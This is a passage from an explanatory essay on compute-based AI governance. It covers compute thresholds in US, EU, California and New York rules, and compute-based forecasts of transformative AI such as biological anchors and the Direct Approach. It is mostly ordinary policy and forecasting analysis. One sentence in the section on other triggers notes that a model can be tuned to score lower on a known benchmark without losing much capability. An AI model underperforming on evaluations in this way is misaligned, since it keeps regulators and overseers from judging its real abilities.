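At the ordinary rate, effective compute grows less between six-monthly reports than Anthropic once allowed between tests. At the doubled rate, it can grow 9x in six months, which exceeds the old 6x buffer. Anthropic may publish sooner, and its rules for significantly more capable models should catch many of these cases, but those rules apply only once someone at the company judges that a model is significantly more capable. The doubled rate would have strained the old scheme too. Anthropic wanted to finish full testing within about a month of reaching the trigger, and a month's growth at that rate would have used up nearly all of the remaining margin, even if the buffer had truly been 6x.

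The main weakness of any such schedule is that effective compute is hard to measure. Raw training compute doesn't account for better methods, and pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan pointed out in his reply to Pachocki. A company could instead test each time its models' scores rise by a set amount on a broad capability index like the one Anthropic already keeps. It would have to run the benchmarks before it knew a full test was due, so it could no longer plan tests from compute alone, but it would not have to predict which dangerous ability comes next.

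## Laws that single out models by training compute

Anthropic could drop its compute trigger by rewriting its own policy. Governments have also put compute thresholds into law, which is harder to change. A legal threshold is simpler than a testing interval. Developers of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute have extra duties, such as reporting to the authorities or testing for dangerous abilities. The United States government adopted the first such threshold in 2023 and dropped it less than 15 months later. The European Union, California and New York have kept theirs.

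### The rules and what they count

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company planning such a run had to tell the federal government, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of its red-teaming. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It did not require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler point out that a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

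The EU AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and imposes heavier duties. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Establishing this takes time, so the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users.

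In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a second, lower compute threshold, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose and so needs documentation and a copyright policy. A draft had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The final figure is 10^23, which is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, such a model would train on about 17 trillion tokens, whereas the Chinchilla ratio would give it 20 billion. The Commission evidently based the threshold on how companies train small models in practice rather than on a scaling law.

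The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments to the Act postponed rules for some high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

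California passed such a law on its second attempt. The first, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a new model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, later recounted critics' warnings that a fixed threshold would go out of date, covering routine work while missing smaller models trained more efficiently. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

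Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53 a year later with the same 10^26 threshold. This law is much lighter and adds a revenue test. Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Legislators first set the revenue test at $100 million to spare startups, then raised it. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's coverage by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, so changing the number now takes another vote.

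New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments. Gluck (2026) compares the amendments with SB 53 in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too.

| Rule | Line | Compute that counts | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Training, not further defined | Revoked in January 2025 |
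| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Everything that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million in training cost | Training, with a separate line for fine-tuning | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

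The state laws may not last. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws on AI model development. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, appears not to use compute at all. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The article mentions no compute threshold. The accord is voluntary and applies to the six companies that signed it, so it doesn't need a threshold to determine which companies it covers.

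### Llama 3.1 against the two lines

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US one. The model would therefore have had to meet the EU's duties for systemic risk but would have fallen outside the executive order. To reach 10^26 operations with a model of this size, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of two in either direction, the model would still fall between the two thresholds. Heim and Koessler don't think the exact method of counting is critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold every year.

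A training run of this size is hard to hide. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand A100s would have needed 20 weeks at full theoretical speed, and real training runs are much slower. A cloud provider renting out the chips could confirm the amount of compute used without seeing the model or its data.

### A first filter, and how much of it needs scaling laws

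Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator can't examine every model and needs an easy way to decide which developers to question. They do not claim that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 FLOP. Other laws use similar shortcuts. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration. In both cases regulators look more closely afterwards, as they would for AI.

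Much of the case for singling out models by training compute doesn't depend on scaling laws. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can verify it because chips can be counted. Compute also tracks cost. By Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate, renting the chips costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most small companies.

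Their claim that thresholds are hard to evade depends more on the research. With the method held fixed, a developer who uses less compute to stay below a threshold gets a worse model. But scaling laws also show how small the difference can be. In the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP raises the loss by only about 0.002. A developer just above the threshold could therefore get below it with almost no effect on the model, while one that wanted to train at 10^26 FLOP would end up with a noticeably worse model unless it had better methods.

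The remaining part is the correlation between compute and capability, where the American and European thresholds differ. The EU set its threshold around the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4, which were clearly both large and capable. The American executive order set its threshold above every model then known, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that reached it. That choice assumed that even larger models would be more capable in ways worth knowing about early. Scaling laws made this assumption much more credible than a few years of experience would have.

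Even so, the order depended only on the direction of the trend. Neither threshold was derived from a fitted curve, and no such curve could have supplied one. A compute-optimal model would have a loss of about 1.912 at the EU threshold of 10^25 and 1.880 at the American threshold of 10^26, and nothing between those values marks where danger begins. Hooker (2024) notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

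### Is the link between compute and risk stable?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, thinks the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", mainly because the relation between compute and performance keeps changing. Better data, fine-tuning and other methods let small models overtake large ones, and Hooker found more and more cases of this on a public leaderboard. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beat Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion beat BLOOM with 176 billion.

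These examples weaken the case for compute thresholds less than they seem to, because they compare parameters, while the laws count training operations. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the usual approximation, training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for the Llama. The Llama therefore had a 22nd of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction is still a serious problem for a fixed compute threshold, though it is roughly what a year and a half of algorithmic progress would produce at the published rate.

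Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, citing Schaeffer and colleagues. Most of the evidence on benchmarks and emergence supports this. Heim and Koessler can reply that a filter only has to include most of the models that might have a dangerous ability, without predicting which abilities they will have. The objection is therefore much stronger against the choice of a particular threshold than against the use of compute. If governments can't tell at what scale models become dangerous, they can't tell whether a threshold is too high to have any effect or so low that it wastes time on harmless models.

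How much a compute threshold's crudeness matters depends on what the law requires once a model crosses it. Heim and Koessler suggest that cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. Reporting a harmless model, for example, is a small burden. The executive order and SB 53 both fit this advice well. The EU Act fits less clearly because it requires providers to reduce risks as well as report them, though they can contest the classification.

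Hooker also questions the priorities of these laws. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but those trends are already visible far below 10^25 FLOP, so a law that covers only models above that threshold does nothing about these problems in smaller ones. This is true, but few people propose to regulate AI by compute alone. The EU Act has separate rules for uses such as hiring and education, and its copyright and documentation duties start at the lower threshold. Heim and Koessler say that most AI rules should not depend on compute.

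### Abilities that move below the line

A fixed compute threshold weakens as training methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a model of a given ability, and the performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. Because both happen together, the biggest spenders usually reach a new ability first and stay ahead while others catch up to the leaders' earlier level.

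According to a published estimate, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, would take 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, about 27 months later. The computation available per dollar also doubles about every 2.1 years. With both trends combined, the cost of training a model to the same level would fall from $70 million to about $4.5 million in two years.

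Pilz and colleagues see this as a reason to watch the largest developers closely, because they will probably encounter dangerous abilities first and can warn everyone else. A compute threshold can identify these developers even if it later misses developers who reach the same abilities with less compute. It can't stop the abilities from spreading, so governments would have to prepare defences before they do. That may not always work. Pilz and colleagues note that someone with an excellent protein-prediction model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

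The pattern also has exceptions, particularly in biology. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, was trained with only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the executive order's threshold for biological models. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for such tools, because there is little research on how they scale and data quality matters more. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover a very large number of laboratories.

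DeepSeek's R1 is the most awkward case for the EU threshold. Its base model, V3, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.5 × 10^24 with the later training that turned it into R1. R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models available at the time, but used about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Commission could still designate such a model, but its staff would first have to identify it and make the case for designation.

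Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, widens the gap. DeepSeek did this with R1, using 800,000 examples. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an invented figure), training its largest distilled model (70 billion parameters) on them once would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the EU threshold. The EU also counts the computation used to write the examples, but both amounts are small compared with the computation used to train R1.

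New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the fine-tuning in the example would cost little more than $1,000. The clause would have covered a large company distilling its own flagship into a major product, but not a small group distilling a frontier model cheaply.

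### Counting what happens after pretraining

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They argued that scaling laws describe only pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the total, and that counting it would require developers to re-measure a model after every small change. They expected later improvements to add some capability, and suggested that regulators might set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for this. But they thought such improvements were unlikely to let a model skip whole generations of scaling.

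The point about size is weaker now. According to one report, Cursor used more compute to post-train a coding model than had gone into pretraining its base model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning methods can replace nine tenths of pretraining compute, which would use up the entire allowance. California and the EU were right to count compute from the later stages of training.

An operation spent on reinforcement learning can add far more ability than one spent on pretraining. DeepSeek's later training added about 5 percent to V3's compute and doubled the model's score on a mathematics competition. No general scaling law relates the total compute from pretraining and reinforcement learning to capability, much as Heim and Koessler had warned. The total is still a fair measure of the size of the developer's project.

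Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every law on frontier AI assumed that progress comes mainly from scaling up pretraining. He argued that if companies turned to reasoning instead, regulators would lose a convenient way to tell which companies to watch, and more companies might reach the frontier by more varied routes. He also thought the EU's compute threshold would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Act's other criteria are vague and an office with limited staff needs a clear cutoff.

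Caputo took as a premise that returns to pretraining had begun to diminish, citing press reports and researchers who expected a shortage of text. That premise looks weaker now, since GPT-4.5 improved about as much as its extra compute implied and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. But the legal argument requires only that models can also gain capability from something other than pretraining, whether or not returns to pretraining are diminishing.

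These laws have an even harder time handling compute used after release. None of the thresholds counts inference compute, and it is not obvious how one could, since users decide how long a model reasons and how many attempts it gets. Caputo suggests that governments monitor inference compute, data and new algorithms alongside training compute. This would give them more complete information, but they would lose much of the simplicity that made training compute attractive.

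### How many models the lines catch

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others above that level. By October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to a second Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025). More recent counts would be uncertain because leading developers, including OpenAI, no longer say how much compute they use.

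The number of models these laws cover will grow if their compute thresholds stay fixed. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a developer using a tenth of the leaders' compute will pass any fixed threshold only 20 months after they do. The EU threshold started at the frontier of training compute and is now well below it.

It isn't clear whether governments should raise or lower a compute threshold over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since the same ability takes less compute each year. But there is reason to raise it if models just above it turn out to be harmless, or if hundreds of small companies cross it. Heim and Koessler read the EU AI Act as requiring the threshold to rise with the frontier, because the Act defines the class of models it singles out by comparison with the most advanced ones. On that reading, a model can leave the class without becoming any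 safer. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

### Other triggers

Laws could single out models by what they cost to train, as SB 1047 partly did. A spending test directly excludes small developers, but the most capable model it exempts would get stronger every year. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If chips kept improving at the same rate, it would buy nearly twice as many two years later, and better algorithms would get more capability from each operation.

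A test based on the developer, like SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, does not have this problem, and it covers companies that can afford to comply. But a new company with a lot of investors' money and few customers could train a very large model and still avoid most of the duties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make.

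Hooker would keep a threshold but base it on an index of several measures instead of compute alone, and adjust it automatically to cover a top percentile of the models released each year. Covering only a top percentile would keep the number of models manageable. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what competitors released. A relative threshold also has the same flaw as one that rises with the frontier, since an ability that was dangerous last year is just as dangerous when more models have it.

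The most direct trigger would be a model's capability, which Heim and Koessler agree tracks risk better than compute does. They object only to using it as a first filter, because a developer would have to build and test a model to learn whether the law required testing. Developers can also tune a model to score lower on a known benchmark without making it much less capable. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest pairing compute with capability evaluations, or with the number of users once a model is on the market.

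## Biological anchors and other compute-based forecasts of when powerful AI arrives

A regulator can use compute as a rough filter without knowing what models above the threshold will be able to do. Forecasters have tried the harder task of predicting when transformative AI will arrive, using estimates of how much compute it would take to train and how fast the available compute is growing.

The best-known compute-based forecast is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Cotra put the median date for transformative AI (TAI) at about 2050. She defined TAI as AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3 percent a year to 30 percent. The report grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though the conclusions were her own.

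### Six estimates of the compute required

Nobody knew how much compute transformative AI would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. She made several estimates of the compute a developer would need using 2020 methods, and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
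| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of work at a time | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, learning from years at a time | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from months or years at a time | 10^38 | 15% |
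| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that TAI would take more compute than any of these.

The lifetime anchor assumes that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 in total, which is only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra raised this estimate about a thousandfold, partly because models need far more data than people do (GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text). She also lowered the probability of very low estimates, reasoning that if TAI needed so little compute, some company would already have built it. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, and added up their computation over about 10^16 seconds.

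Brain-sized networks got 65 percent of the probability. Cotra calculated their training compute with this formula:

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model needs for one second of work at human speed. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of work a developer must observe to tell whether a change has improved the model. Predicting text has a very short horizon, because each prediction can be checked against the next token. Learning to master unfamiliar video games might have a horizon of an hour. K·P^α is the number of horizon-length stretches of work the model has to learn from, which grows with its number of parameters, P.

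In the medium-horizon case, F is 10^16, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolved ones. P is 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses, and H is about 32,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours. In a worked example elsewhere in the report, she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. Together these give:

10^16 × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

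Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, which gave her the lower median of 3 × 10^34.

### From an amount of compute to a date

The forecast also depends on the price of compute, how much companies will spend and how fast algorithms improve. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the values Cotra chose. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until 2040 and then growing more slowly to a maximum of 1 percent of the largest national economy's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

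The table applies these values to the medium-horizon anchor. It assumes that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every three years, and that American GDP grows by 3 percent a year from $21 trillion in 2020. Spending reaches its cap by 2047.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest run | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Equivalent in 2020 FLOP |
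|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 3x | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $181 billion | 102x | 4.7 × 10^32 |
| 2047 | 1.8 × 10^20 | $466 billion | 512x | 4.2 × 10^34 |

The available compute passes the short-horizon anchor of 10^31 in about 2036 and 3 × 10^34 in 2047, which is close to Cotra's overall median. A 3,000-fold difference in the compute required moves the date by only 11 years because the available compute grows exponentially.

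In 2020 Cotra put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15 percent. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised it to 35 percent and moved her median to 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think short-horizon training was more likely to be enough, and found that AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

### What the forecast assumed about capability

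This calculation gives only the year in which somebody could afford the compute. To forecast TAI from it, Cotra had to assume that a model trained with enough compute would have the necessary abilities. Her evidence was indirect. Machine learning had already produced skills such as object recognition with far less computation than evolution had used. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took less computation to train than, by her estimate, all animal brains perform in a second. Her framework also implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she saw nothing that obviously contradicted this. That is a weak test, since nobody knows how to compare GPT-3's abilities with a bee's. Cotra gave an 80 percent chance that the amount of compute in the long-horizon estimate or a lower one would be enough, but could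 see how somebody else might say one in three.

Cotra took her second assumption, that the data required grows as P^0.8, largely from Kaplan and colleagues. In the discussion of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she noted that the Chinchilla result implies that data should grow in direct proportion to P. At 20 data points per parameter, the network in the example would need about nine times as much data as the old formula gives, which would delay the date by about four years. This part of the forecast was the closest to a measured scaling law, but the law came from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Cotra applied it to one with 300 trillion.

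The third assumption was that training compute grows in proportion to the horizon, the amount of work a model needs for each lesson. If a model needs nine hours of work per lesson instead of 32 seconds, its training takes a thousand times more compute. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. In favour of a long horizon, she argued that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution had selected for this ability over generations lasting months or years. A shorter horizon might be enough because people can reward good short-term behaviour, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's Dota system trained with a horizon of only about two minutes but beat people at a game that takes about 20.

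Later evidence did not settle how horizon length affects the amount of data needed for training. In reinforcement learning experiments, one part of the data requirement grew with the horizon and another did not, so simply multiplying by the horizon can overstate the total. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* argues that expert teams have probably measured many of the relevant exponents wrongly, and that anyone is unlikely to measure horizons well enough to use them in forecasts.

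### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which was meant to avoid biology altogether. It uses a model's loss to estimate how much the model can write before a reader can tell that it isn't human.

The idea comes from splitting a model's loss into two parts. One is the unpredictability of the text itself, E in the Chinchilla formula. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Imagine a judge who knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text by a person. On average, each token adds evidence equal to the KL divergence, in nats, that a person wrote it. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90 percent sure needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. The number of tokens required, k, is therefore roughly:

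k ≈ 2.2 / KL

In the re-fitted formula, Chinchilla's loss is 0.156 above the floor, so the judge needs about 14 tokens. With ten times the compute, the gap falls to 0.104 and the judge needs 21.

*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, an early statement of the idea, calls this length k-performance. If a model can write something as long as a scientific paper that a trained judge can't distinguish from human writing, it can presumably do much of a scientist's work. The method also accounts for human judges being worse than the ideal one.

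Suppose a human judge needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge (an invented figure) and the paper is 10,000 tokens long. The KL divergence then has to fall to 0.011. Extending the re-fitted formula gives a requirement of about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, while the original Chinchilla constants give about 2 × 10^32. The two fits use largely the same experiments but differ by a factor of a hundred because the answer depends on the gap between the loss and the lowest achievable loss, which nobody can observe. The judge's skill matters even more, since the re-fitted formula gives about 6 × 10^39 FLOP if the model has to fool the ideal judge.

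Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines such an estimate with trends in investment, hardware and algorithms, much as Cotra did. Its default settings give a median year of 2036 for TAI and a 70 percent probability of TAI by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. Those settings extrapolate past trends and are not the considered view of Epoch's staff.

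Epoch treats the result as an upper bound on the compute required, since a model might transform the economy without imitating people so closely. But a model could pass the judge's test and still be unable to do the job. KL divergence measures how well the model predicts each token, regardless of how much depends on that token, and one wrong step can ruin a proof. Published papers also leave out most of the failed experiments behind them, so a model could learn to write convincing papers without learning to do research.

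Conversely, a reader might recognise a model's writing at once even though the model is better at mathematics than most people. The Direct Approach would also miss gains from reinforcement learning, which do not appear in pretraining loss.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

Tom Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates the share of economic tasks that AI can perform as effective compute grows, rather than treating TAI as arriving all at once. Davidson's best guess was that AI that can do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times more effective compute than AI that can readily do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value.

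That would take ten years at the 2.5-fold annual growth in the original version. Davidson's median was only three years because his model, unlike Cotra's, includes a feedback loop in which AI that can do some of the work attracts investment and helps researchers improve chips and algorithms.

The size of the gap has much less support than the loop. Davidson combined seven considerations, including how AI abilities change with model size in different fields and how animals' behaviour changes with brain size, but he had no measured curve of automated tasks against compute. The benchmark studies suggest that such a curve would be irregular for single tasks, although an average over the whole economy might be smoother.

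### The argument about the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the biological comparison gave forecasters almost no useful information. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he imagines arguing with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that we can't infer how much computation a very different machine would need from how much a brain performs. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the estimates irrelevant. He predicts, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another estimate of this kind showing that AI is 30 years away.

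Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was still useful for setting limits. Even if the brain is a poor guide, it would be surprising if researchers could not build TAI with as much computation as evolution used, and Cotra thought it 90 percent likely that they could. This is a good defence of the evolution anchor as a rough upper limit on compute, but a weaker defence of the 2050 median, which depends on how Cotra distributed probability among the lower estimates. If the method only sets limits, and new AI techniques will probably need less compute than those limits, forecasters should expect TAI before the median date, as Yudkowsky did.

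In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected mainly that the report averages estimates that contradict each other. Averaging doesn't make any of them more reliable, and Cotra had to choose the weights by judgement. However, the blogger Scott Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, that keeping only the estimate for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

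The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist thought the forecast was mostly an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. He also mentioned that its figure for algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Cotra herself had written that she had "done very little research" on the subject, and this figure turned out to be the worst part of the forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress.

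### Errors in the inputs

Transformative AI (TAI), as Cotra defines it, had not arrived by the end of 2026. Her median date is still untested, but we can check the inputs to her forecast. Her figures imply that the largest training run would grow from about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 4 × 10^26 in 2025, or about 4.2-fold a year. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) cites Epoch's estimate that it grew four- to fivefold a year. Cotra expected the 2025 run to cost more than the $400 million Epoch estimates for GPT-4.5, but she underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy.

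Superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, did worse on spending. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, they expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. By mid-2023 this was already clearly too low. Putting their inputs into Cotra's model moves its median forecast to about 2090.

The large error in Cotra's inputs was her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, because researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for a transformative task that nobody has yet trained a model to do. Epoch estimates that algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year. Alexander explains the error by citing later research that found much faster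 progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

The table repeats the earlier calculation, changing only the rate of algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards.

| Algorithmic progress | Short horizon, 10^31 FLOP | Medium horizon, 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the requirement every 3 years | 2036 | 2047 |
| Halves it every 16 months, as for AlexNet | 2032 | 2039 |
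| Cuts it threefold every year, as Epoch estimates | 2028 | 2033 |

For the medium horizon, this input moves the date by 14 years. More than half of that comes from Cotra's decision to slow the AlexNet rate. That decision was partly a judgement about capability, since she was guessing how much benchmark progress would carry over to TAI. The 2033 date also requires threefold gains to continue for 13 years, and nobody has measured algorithmic progress on a transformative task.

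### Errors in the link to capability

Crox reran Davidson's model, changing the inputs and the link between inputs and capability, first separately and then together. The original model predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. Using Epoch's growth rates moved the date to late 2034. Keeping the old growth rates but using a new estimate of what AI could already do moved it to 2032. Making both changes moved it to late 2028. After Crox allowed for slower growth in spending and research, the average across scenarios was about 2030.

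The link between compute and capability therefore mattered slightly more than the inputs, but Crox had much less evidence for correcting it. For the new estimate, Crox guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research and development. This lowered the estimated effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Crox admitted that the 2.5 percent figure was hard to ground in data.

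The effective horizon is also still in dispute. Cotra's horizon describes how much work a model needs to do for each lesson in training, not the longest task it can do afterwards. Alexander thinks events have ruled out the shortest horizon because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds, or even hours, and is not yet transformative, but that argument is about what models can do after training. Today's models learned mostly by predicting the next token, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with quick, checkable results. Their success on tasks that take people hours suggests that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones, which makes the anchors that require less compute more plausible.

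Davidson's feedback loop looks better supported than it did at the start of 2026. Alexander wrote in February that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. By November, Anthropic had announced that its rate of progress met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, though most of the evidence is not public.

### Forecasts of capability up to October 2026

Most forecasts of specific abilities have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were somewhat closer, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also scored his own forecasts.

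The largest errors were in mathematics and programming. In August 2025, Todd expected the best AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He expected 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey thought AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

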